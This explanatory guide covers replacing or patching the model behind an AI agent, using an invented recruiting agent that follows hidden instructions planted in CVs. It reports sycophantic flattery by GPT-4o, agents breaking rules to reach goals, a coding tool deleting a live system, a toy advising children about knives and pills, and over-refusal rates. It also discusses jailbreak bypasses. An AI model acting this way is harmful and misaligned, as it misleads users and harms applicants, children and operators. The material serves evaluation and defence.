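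The failure rates are uncertain too. If the agency tested each option on 100 attacks, the 6-point difference in attack success has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so there may be no difference. Without that benefit, the replacement would save only the $45,000 a year from fewer wrong refusals and take 32 months to pay for itself. With 1,000 attacks on each option, the margin falls to about 2 points. The agency should repeat the calculation with the low and high ends of each estimate. If the answer changes, more testing is probably worth the money.

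A patch can also have running costs that the formula leaves out. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that IPIGuard, a defence against hijacking, cut the attack success rate below 1%. It used 14,605 tokens (word fragments) and 13.88 seconds per task, and left the agent's success on ordinary work at 67.7%. At 200,000 tasks a year, that is about 2.9 billion tokens. They would cost at least $29,000 at $10 per million input tokens, Anthropic's launch price for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The tasks the agent no longer completes could easily cost more.

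An incomplete cost model can make a useless agent look good. *ConfGuard* (2026) priced the decisions of an agent that plans machine maintenance. With the full defence, an ordinary decision cost $6.90 on average, including $3.60 for referring 8% of decisions elsewhere. Each successful attack cost $50,000. In one test, the undefended agent appeared to cost nothing. It had never acted on predictions of machine failure, and the cost model didn't charge for the inspections it ordered.

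### Harms that need a fixed limit

The agency can reasonably put a price on wrong refusals, because it bears the loss itself and can correct the mistake by reading the CV. Discrimination is different because the applicants bear most of the loss. In the earlier invented audit, about 100 people a year lost a place on a shortlist because of their names. At $5 each, that comes to $500, so the agency would always come out ahead by leaving the bias alone. A higher price doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough saving elsewhere, such as a discount from the provider, could still count as a reason to accept discrimination.

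The agency should also count wrong refusals by group, because average costs don't show who bears them. The total would be $60,000 even if most of the 12,000 wrongly refused CVs came from one group.

The expected loss from grave harm is hard to estimate because its probability and size are both poorly known. Suppose an agent could cause a loss of $100 million, and 3,000 test attacks have all failed. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. With 50 attempts a year, the expected loss would be between zero and about $5 million a year, which is too wide to guide a decision. Even the agency's replacement model would have a 78% chance of at least one successful attack in a year, if the attempts were independent. That risk may be tolerable if each successful attack costs $40,000, but not if one could kill someone.

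Developers use fixed thresholds for some harms of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's threshold for turning on its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse is that a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI turned them on for gpt-5-thinking, one of the GPT-5 models, as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

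Setting a fixed limit still involves judgement, because someone has to decide whether a gap of 2 points is acceptable, and the human recruiters who would replace the agent may have a larger gap. The employer should set the limit before it sees any results and, if it can, test its recruiters on the same pairs of CVs. It should then reject every option that exceeds a limit and compare the costs of the rest. If no option passes, it should withdraw the agent from that task, however cheap the agent is.

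### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

Going back to an earlier version is usually the easiest replacement, because the operator already knows how that version behaves. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of what went wrong.

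The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But user approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It now allows behavioral problems to block a release, even if they are hard to measure.

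OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the two system prompts. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt. The company later confirmed that the phrase about vibes wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary fix while it restored the earlier version. If OpenAI had accepted the first diagnosis, it might have changed only the prompt.

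OpenAI reported that the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it published no measurements. Its GPT-5 system card later noted that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than post-training. The prompt was still a sensible first step, because it took effect while the slower repair was under way.

OpenAI could go back because it still had the previous version and controlled the servers that ran it. Few people could have come to depend on the update, which was only a few days old. An API customer can go back only if the provider still offers the old version under its own name. OpenAI will shut down its two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027.

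The customer also needs the prompts and tests used with the old version, and should keep its own copies. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation tools and its service for storing reusable prompts, so customers who relied on them had to move that material elsewhere.

Returning to a known version needs less evidence than adopting a new one, since it is quick and easy to reverse. OpenAI didn't wait for a crossed test before rolling back its April update to GPT-4o. But a rollback removes only what the update added. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the model was still sycophantic after the rollback. In tests before GPT-5's release, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with the GPT-5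 model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so part of the improvement on the company's own test is to be expected. The live figures are better evidence, though preliminary. They suggest that new post-training reduced a fault that neither a prompt nor a return to the earlier version had removed. However, GPT-5 scored worse than GPT-4o in some other categories, such as threatening hate speech.

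### Fine-tuning the present model

A deployer that can fine-tune its model may be able to correct one fault without changing everything else. This makes most sense when the fault is specific, the deployer has many examples of the right behavior, and the model will remain available long enough to justify the work.

The main risk is that training on harmless examples can weaken the model's refusals, as Seth and colleagues found. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Toxicity filters can't catch such examples because nothing in them is toxic.

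*DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, the models it tested complied with harmful requests more often, even though their internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A fine-tuned model may therefore correctly label a request as dangerous when asked, yet still fulfil it, so the deployer has to test how the model responds to harmful requests.

Researchers may eventually make fine-tuning safer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on a public collection of ordinary instructions. The models' answers to harmful requests then scored 0.20 to 0.30 for harmfulness, substantially more than before the training. Versions that had selected weights removed before fine-tuning scored 0.04 to 0.15. The improvement was largest in the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and smallest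 in the largest (32 billion), so it may not carry over to the much larger models that many agents use.

An employer that fine-tunes its model to ignore instructions in CVs should treat the result as a new model and repeat all its tests, including those for bias. Fine-tuning is therefore closer to a replacement than to a patch in how much testing it needs.

### Sending some requests to another model

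Routing replaces the model for only some requests. A classifier sends the requests that the usual model handles badly to a second model.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced such a system for conversations that show signs of acute distress. ChatGPT would send them to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen, because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's tests. Later that month, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the company was testing the system. It switched models for single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

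Anthropic's routing for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, works in the opposite direction, sending risky requests to less capable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice when the model changes. When the company launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

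API customers have to set up the switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping and the code 200, which normally means success. An agent that checks only the code could lose an applicant without reporting an error. The classifiers also examine everything the model reads, including files, so an honest CV from a security engineer might trigger a block even though the recruiter typed nothing unusual.

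How much routing helps depends mostly on what the classifier misses. If it catches a share *q* of the attacks, and the two models fail at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*) *r*₁ + *q* *r*₂

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the hidden instructions, and the current model fails at 24% and the replacement at 4%, as in the invented crossed test. The overall failure rate is 8%, and more than half of it comes from attacks the classifier missed. Replacing the model for every CV would bring the rate down to 4%.

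Routing also works badly when the agent ranks applicants. If two models score applicants for the same job, a difference between the models could look like a difference between the applicants. The employer could avoid this by sending all 200 applications for a vacancy to the second model whenever the classifier flags one of them. But even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier would flag at least one honest CV in about 87% of vacancies. The employer would be paying for two models and using the second most of the time. Routing by an applicant's name or background would be worse, because it would treat groups differently by design. Routing is better suited to agents that handle each request separately, such as one that answers customers' questions.

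### Common errors

A single striking transcript proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether another model would do the same. In one case from the bypass of Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers reported, the model wrote code to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it, so switching to any of them would not have removed the behavior. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the test is good and easy to copy. The employer should run the input from an alarming transcript through several models before it concludes that the problem is specific to one of them. It should still take the transcript seriously, since the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off were right.

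Teams can also easily blame the model for damage that its permissions made possible. According to a Financial Times report described by The Decoder, an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 when it deleted a system to recreate it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

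The two accounts are compatible, though Amazon naturally prefers the one that clears its product. The tool may have made a bad choice, and somebody had given it permission to carry it out. A better model might make such choices less often, but with the same permissions its worst mistake would be just as bad. Restricting permissions limits the damage from any model, so the employer should do that first and then test whether the model still needs replacing.

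The opposite error is to keep adding patches. People often assume that each new filter will catch what the others miss, but this is true only if the filters fail on different inputs. If two filters let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.6, they would miss 6.4%.

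*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards, separately and in combination, on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open-weight model. None of the four pairs tested stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone. All seven together let through 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the best safeguard alone, a difference that could easily be chance. But they refused 83% of harmless prompts, while the best safeguard alone refused 26% and the unprotected model 8%. When tested separately, the safeguards refused only 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them, and the combination refused 23 more.

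A newer model would probably refuse fewer harmless prompts, but the employer still has to test its patches together. The employer should decide in advance how many kinds of patch to try and how long to spend on them. If they all fail, it should start testing other models instead of writing another filter.

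## Choosing and testing the new model

A new model can cure the failure that prompted the change and still make the agent less safe. It may fall for different attacks, disadvantage a different group of applicants, or answer in a form that the agent's software can't read. The employer can guard against this in nine steps:

1. Shortlist models by their results on the failure that prompted the change. Published security rankings can narrow the field if they measure the same kind of attack.
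2. Write down, before any testing, how much loss is tolerable on everything else the agent does.
3. Adapt the prompt to each candidate.
4. Run the agent's own safety, fairness and task tests on each candidate, in the complete harness.
5. Compare the old and new models case by case as well as on average.
6. Run both models side by side on current work, using only the old one's results.
7. Release the new model in stages.
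8. Keep a way back for a fixed period.
9. Remove the old model from every fallback.

### When a newer version is less safe

Switching to the newest model from the same provider doesn't reliably make an agent safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks rules to reach a goal. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest rises, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to be due to chance.

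A model family's resistance to attack can also get worse in one generation and better in the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to evolve attacks against Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The three runs against Gemma 2 varied widely, but every run against Gemma 3 had a higher rate than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

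Mitra also tested each generation with the attacks evolved against the others. Only 1.4% to 2.8% of these attacks worked on Gemma 4, so a team that reused its old attacks would have underestimated that model's weakness at least fourfold. The models tested had at most 31 billion parameters and a small language model graded the answers, so the order of the three generations is more reliable than the exact rates.

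Comparing only a family's first and latest versions can hide a dip in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested whether AI-written code is secure as well as functional. In three families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between functionality and security widened at a middle version before it narrowed. The employer should compare each candidate with the exact version it uses now.

A newer model may refuse more or less often than the one it replaces. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused far less by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which tested open-weight models, found that refusals differed more between families than between generations of one family. For example, the rate of wrong refusals rose only from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama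 3.1 8B. An employer whose agent refuses too much will probably see a bigger change from switching families than from moving to a newer model in the same family.

Fairness needs the same care, because a new version can lose one bias and gain another, as Granite 4 did in post-training. An employer that tested only for the bias in the original complaint would miss the new bias.

A more capable new model can also add risk, because it may complete a harmful action that the old one would have failed to carry out.

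### Why averages mislead

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much an average score can hide when a customer upgrades to a new model. They ran each of 900 public test items 50 times on each of three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items included 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following exact instructions. For each item, the requests differed only in the model's name.

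They then compared each item's pass rates on the old and new models and put the item in one of these groups:

- **Reliably better or worse:** the pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points, and a statistical test (Fisher's exact test) ruled out chance.
- **Practically equivalent:** the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely between −20 and +20 points.
- **Inconclusive:** everything else.

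For example, if an item passed 45 times out of 50 on the old model and 30 times out of 50 on the new one, the new model is reliably worse on that item. A drop from 45 passes to 38 is inconclusive, because the measured fall is 14 percentage points but the true fall could be more than 20.

Because they tested so many items, Xu and Wu used a stricter threshold than usual, chosen to keep false alarms to about 5% of the changes they flagged. As a further check, they shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times and repeated the classification. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item counted as changed.

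| Upgrade | Test | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
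| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on instructions by 1.9 points, but 25 of the 300 items became reliably worse. A customer who looked only at the average would have approved the upgrade without seeing those declines.

Running each item once isn't enough to find such cases. Xu and Wu report that single runs detected none of the 457 reliable changes, but this is true by definition, since one answer from each model can never show a statistically significant difference. Their raw counts are more informative. When they picked one answer per item from each model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions showed up as a change from right to wrong, so a single run would miss more than half of them. Another 88 items changed from right to wrong without having reliably regressed, so half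 of the apparent regressions would be doubtful.

If fifty runs per case cost too much, the employer can test in two rounds. They could first run every case ten times on each model, then give 50 new runs to the cases that look worse on the new one. A case whose pass rate falls from 100% to 80% has an 89% chance of failing at least once in the first ten runs.

The result also depends on how strictly the employer grades. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small format differences. A person reading the answers might not notice such differences, but the recruitment agent's software has to turn each answer into a ranked list, so the employer should use strict scoring.

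These percentages are probably higher than most deployments would see, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. They also studied only one provider. But regressions occur in ordinary work too. Xu and Wu cite a study in which the company Toloka tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business tasks and found that performance on some individual tasks got worse.

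Predicting which cases will regress would save the employer a lot of testing. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested possible predictors on five updates of small open-weight models. They tried the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far its outputs or internal activity had moved from the old model's. No measure was best for every task and update. On one multiple-choice test, when a regressed question was compared with one that had not regressed, the new model was less confident on the regressed question 82% to 85% of the time, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Across all questions, the figure was 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

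Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, of three more correct answers on 164 programming problems. Sending requests back would be a bad idea for the recruitment agent anyway, because the old model is the one that follows hidden instructions.

### Retuning the prompt for each candidate

A prompt written for one model may work poorly with another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used two prompts to have successive versions of several models grade a text's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then compared the grades with human ones. One prompt asks for a grade directly. The other has the model score how well the text answers a list of questions, and those scores determine the grade.

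When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, the two prompts gave opposite results:

| Prompt | Correct grades, GPT-4o Mini | Correct grades, GPT-5 Mini | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.8% | 35.6% | 28.0% |
| List of questions | 39.0% | 45.1% | 11.5% |

The first two columns of figures cover texts from 2019, and the last also covers texts from 2020. The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades, because accuracy could not otherwise have fallen by 20 points. The new model therefore got wrong nearly half of what the old one got right.

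The direct prompt is sometimes safer than the list of questions. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the direct prompt lost 4.8% of grades and the list lost 11.5%. The employer can't tell in advance which prompt will lose fewer grades when the model is replaced.

Yu and colleagues kept both prompts fixed, so their results don't show how much retuning would recover. But some errors look easy to repair. In 18.3% of the Gemini Flash regressions with the list of questions, the newer model reasoned soundly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. If ordinary code calculated the grade from the model's findings, the model couldn't make that mistake.

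The employer should begin with a short prompt for each candidate and add back only the lines from the old prompt that prove necessary in testing, since some of them probably correct habits that the new model doesn't have. It should spend about the same effort on each candidate and then test on fresh cases. Otherwise the old model has an unfair advantage, because its prompt has had months of corrections.

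### Production contracts

Chishti and colleagues propose that a deployer write a "production contract", a list of rules that any model must meet, each with a measurable threshold. The deployer groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" then checks each group's results against that group's threshold and blocks the model change if any group falls short. For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output have the right format, and that there be no security violations.

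Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Authentication and database code stayed mostly stable across models, but structured output changed a good deal. One model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The trial was small, and they admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. No number of clean runs can prove that a model meets a threshold of zero violations.

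The main advantage of separate gates is that a gain in one area can't hide a loss in another. Here is a contract for the recruitment agent, with invented results from samples large enough that chance plays little part:

| Test | Limit | Old model | Model 2, old prompt | Model 2, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that work | 5% | 24% | 4% | 2% |
| Honest CVs wrongly held back | 1% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
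| Gap in selection rates between groups | 2 points | 4.6 points | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Rankings the software can't read | 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

Model 2 resists hidden instructions with either prompt. With the old prompt, it holds back too many honest CVs and often returns a ranking that the software can't read. The new prompt solves both problems but widens the gap between groups, so the employer still can't release the agent. The employer must rerun all the tests after every change to the prompt, including those the agent has already passed.

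Some limits cap how much worse the new model can be than the old one. Suppose the employer will accept a fall of up to 2 points in how often the agent agrees with experienced recruiters, and tests both models on the same 1,000 CVs. Only the old model agrees with the recruiters on 65 CVs, only the new model agrees on 60, and the two do equally well on the rest (these numbers are invented). The measured loss is half a point, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The new model hasn't yet passed, because the true loss could be 2.7 points. With 4,000 CVs and the same proportions, the loss would be at most about 1.6 points, and the new model would pass.

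### Counting changed outcomes

The employer can also count how many applicants would get a different result, without deciding which result is right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

*D* = Pr[ *g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is how a version of the agent handles it, such as by answering, refusing or passing it to a person. *D* is the share of requests whose outcome differs between the two versions.

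Suppose the employer runs 1,000 past applications through both versions of its agent. These numbers are invented:

| | New: shortlist | New: reject | New: ask a recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: shortlist | 240 | 26 | 4 |
| Old: reject | 25 | 665 | 10 |
| Old: ask a recruiter | 3 | 7 | 20 |

The shortlist shrinks only from 270 applicants to 268, but 75 applicants get a different outcome, so *D* is 7.5%. Some of that is due to chance, and the employer can estimate how much by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 3% of applications, the new model probably accounts for more than half of the drift.

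Drift isn't necessarily bad, since the old outcome may have been wrong. The employer can use the statistic to find the 75 applications a recruiter should read. The employer should also check which groups the 30 people dropped from the shortlist belong to. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe failures should hold for each affected group, not just on average.

The statistic misses any change that leaves the kind of outcome the same. For example, it doesn't count a change that moves an applicant from first place to last on the shortlist, or one that drops a qualification from an applicant's summary. The employer therefore also needs to compare ranks and check the summaries.

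Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set of requests, to compare versions, and on a fresh set, to see how the agent handles new kinds of requests.

### Side-by-side runs and staged release

In a side-by-side run, both models process current applications, but the recruiters see only the old model's ranking. A few vacancies are enough to reveal common faults. If the new model mishandles one application in 100, the employer will almost certainly see examples among 1,000 applications, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing. At most about one of those 1,000 CVs would contain a hidden instruction, so the employer needs its own test CVs to check whether the new model resists such instructions.

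People will have to judge only some of the differences. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chooses a replacement model for a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. Verint scores correctness, refusals and style automatically, then uses a limited number of human judgements to correct those scores.

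Suppose an automatic grader passes 95% of good summaries and 30% of bad ones, and passes 88% of the new model's summaries. The corrected share of good summaries is then about (88 − 30) / (95 − 30), or 89%. The employer should have people label a sample of summaries from each model, because the grader's error rates may differ between the two.

The first live stage could cover two of the employer's 40 vacancies, with a recruiter reading every CV, and the next could cover ten. Each vacancy should use only one model. The employer should decide beforehand what would stop the release, such as any breach of the contract.

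Going back to the old model means restoring its prompt, filters and settings too, and it can introduce new errors. Yu and colleagues found that upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of previously correct grades wrong, while going back made 21.8% wrong. The employer's old model also has the fault that prompted the change. If the new model fails, it may be safer to have recruiters rank the applicants by hand until the employer finds the cause.

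A named person should decide whether to return to the old model. But many agents automatically call a second model if the first is slow or unavailable. If that second model is still the old one, an outage will send applicants to the model the employer rejected, possibly without anyone noticing. The employer should search its code, scheduled jobs and stored settings for the old model's name, block the agent's access to that model, and then simulate an outage to see what happens.

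A forgotten fallback will eventually stop working too. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications that had moved away from retired models. Four in five of these moves came after the model had stopped responding, and the failures were often silent. A fallback can stay broken even longer because nobody uses it until something else fails.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, and its owners can choose which language model it uses. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma gave children unsafe answers. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail when it ran on GPT-4o, its default model. In other tests, when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it told researchers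 where to find knives, pills and matches.

OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, then resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". The menu of models now included GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. FoloToy also said it had strengthened its content filters and added safety rules.

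There was some reason to expect the newer models to do better. PIRG's conversations with Kumma had lasted up to an hour, and OpenAI said GPT-5 had become much more reliable in long conversations, according to FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*.

When PIRG retested Kumma for its 2026 report, the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Testing longer chats matters because two of the other six toys, the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs panda, became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo had promised a review after failing in 2025, but its bunny gave sexually explicit answers again. Amazon has since removed both brands' AI toys, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*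 (Giella, 2026).

The new tests are good evidence that Kumma improved, but not that a new model was the reason, because FoloToy changed its filters and the models it offered at the same time. Landymore could not establish which model the bear used by default after its return, and neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. The original model is also in some doubt, since *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes Kumma as using GPT-4o mini.

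The first tests also suggest that the models weren't the whole problem. Two models from different developers gave unsafe answers in the same bear, although on different subjects, so the filters around them were too weak for both. Running GPT-4o with the new filters and GPT-5.1 with the old ones could have separated the effects of the model and the filters. FoloToy would also have had to test every other model on the menu, because replacing the default doesn't help a child whose parents choose a different one.

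## Recommending a different model, and what follows from it

The person who tests an agent often can't decide alone to change its model. A head of recruitment, a purchasing department or a board makes that decision, and they won't rerun the tests. They need a short document with a recommendation for what to do now and enough detail for another engineer to check it.

### What a recommendation contains

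The table lists the parts of a recommendation, with sample entries for the recruitment agent. All the numbers are invented, and most come from the earlier worked examples.

| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Stop ranking applicants with model 1 today. Move to model 2 once it passes all four limits in the production contract. |
| Failure and its rate | Hidden instructions wrongly promoted the applicant in 24% of 200 test CVs. Separately, with names removed, CVs that suggest one background advance 4.6 points less often than CVs that suggest another, give or take 2.2. |
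| Evidence that it follows the model | Hidden instructions worked on model 1 in both harnesses (24% and 30%) and much less often on model 2 (4% and 7%). The gap between groups doesn't clearly follow the model. On model 2 it was 0.9 points with one prompt and 3.4 with another. |
| Patches tried | Against hidden instructions, a new prompt and an input filter let too many attacks through, and a stricter filter held back 6.5% of honest CVs. Against the gap, a fairness instruction failed with shorter shortlists, and removing names wasn't enough. |
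| Alternatives tested | Model 2. Nobody has yet tested the recruiters on the same pairs of CVs. |
| Remaining risk | With its new prompt, model 2 follows 2% of hidden instructions. At eight attempts a year, that is about one success in six years. Its 3.4-point gap is above the 2-point limit, so it can't go live yet. |
| Interim limits | Recruiters rank the applicants. The agent only arranges interviews. |
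| What would reverse the advice | A patch that keeps model 1 within every limit on fresh tests. If model 2 is still over a limit after three months, withdraw the agent from ranking. |

The two complaints need separate entries because the evidence against model 1 is strong on hidden instructions and weak on the gap between groups. A manager who read only "model 1 fails both tests" would expect replacing the model to fix both problems.

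The entry on reversal helps the reader judge which news matters. If model 1's provider announces a better version next month, the employer should run it through the same tests, but the announcement alone doesn't change the recommendation. The engineer should also attach the configuration record and the failing cases, name the person who decides, and state that the results are no longer valid once anyone changes a model, prompt or filter.

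Interim limits should take effect before anyone decides whether to replace the model. They may have to last for months, so they should be limits the recruiters can tolerate.

### Reporting the fault to the developer

The employer should tell the model's developer once it has reproduced the failure in a clean setup and traced it to the model, even if it hasn't chosen a replacement yet. Other customers may have the same problem and can't retrain a closed model themselves. If the failure could seriously hurt someone, the employer should report it immediately and finish the diagnosis afterwards.

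A useful report includes the model's full identifier, the host, the time of the requests and the settings. It also includes the shortest context that still produces the failure, the number of runs and failures, and the results on other models. The employer should use an invented CV, because sending a real one would share an applicant's personal data with the developer for a new purpose. The employer should send the report privately and not publish the text that triggers the failure while the developer investigates.

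Some developers have special channels for reporting particular problems. Anthropic opened one for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. A CV that changes a ranking doesn't belong there, so the employer would use its provider's ordinary support or security contact.

Anthropic's draft severity scale was written for cybersecurity, but it can help the employer describe the fault. The hidden instructions rate low on the first two criteria because they give an attacker little new capability and work on only one task. They rate high on the other two because they take almost no effort to use and are easy to find. The scale doesn't fit the gap between groups, which involves no attacker, so the employer should send the paired results for that.

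The developer's fix may change the agent again, as when the new classifier for Fable 5 blocked harmless programming requests more often. The employer should ask when a fix will go live and rerun its tests after that. A developer of open-weight models can publish a corrected version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Grok in the US government

A warning about a model doesn't always stop its use. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* described a report that a team studying AI at the General Services Administration had sent to the agency's top officials. The team concluded that Grok's failures weren't limited to rare cases but reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

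In SplxAI's test, a short system prompt removed most of Grok 4's failures, so the model's bad result without guards doesn't show how a guarded agent will behave. But that result does mean every office using Grok has to add guards and keep them working.

The finding is probably the biggest problem for platforms where people write their own prompts. One is USAi, where federal employees try out models from several companies. GSA launched it in August 2025 without Grok, which was still under review, according to FedScoop. In February 2026 the site showed xAI's logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was missing.

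The Pentagon went ahead with Grok. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that it would run inside the department's network (WYSU, 2026). In February, xAI signed an agreement covering classified systems, where Claude had been the only model available, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

The Journal's sources said that the Pentagon's responsible AI team had circulated memos warning officials about Grok's safety. They also said that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that didn't apply to Claude. According to the same sources, the head of the Pentagon team, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

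Grok also had advantages that a safety test doesn't measure. xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow every lawful use, a demand Anthropic had refused. Officials found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games, where a readiness to comply may even help.

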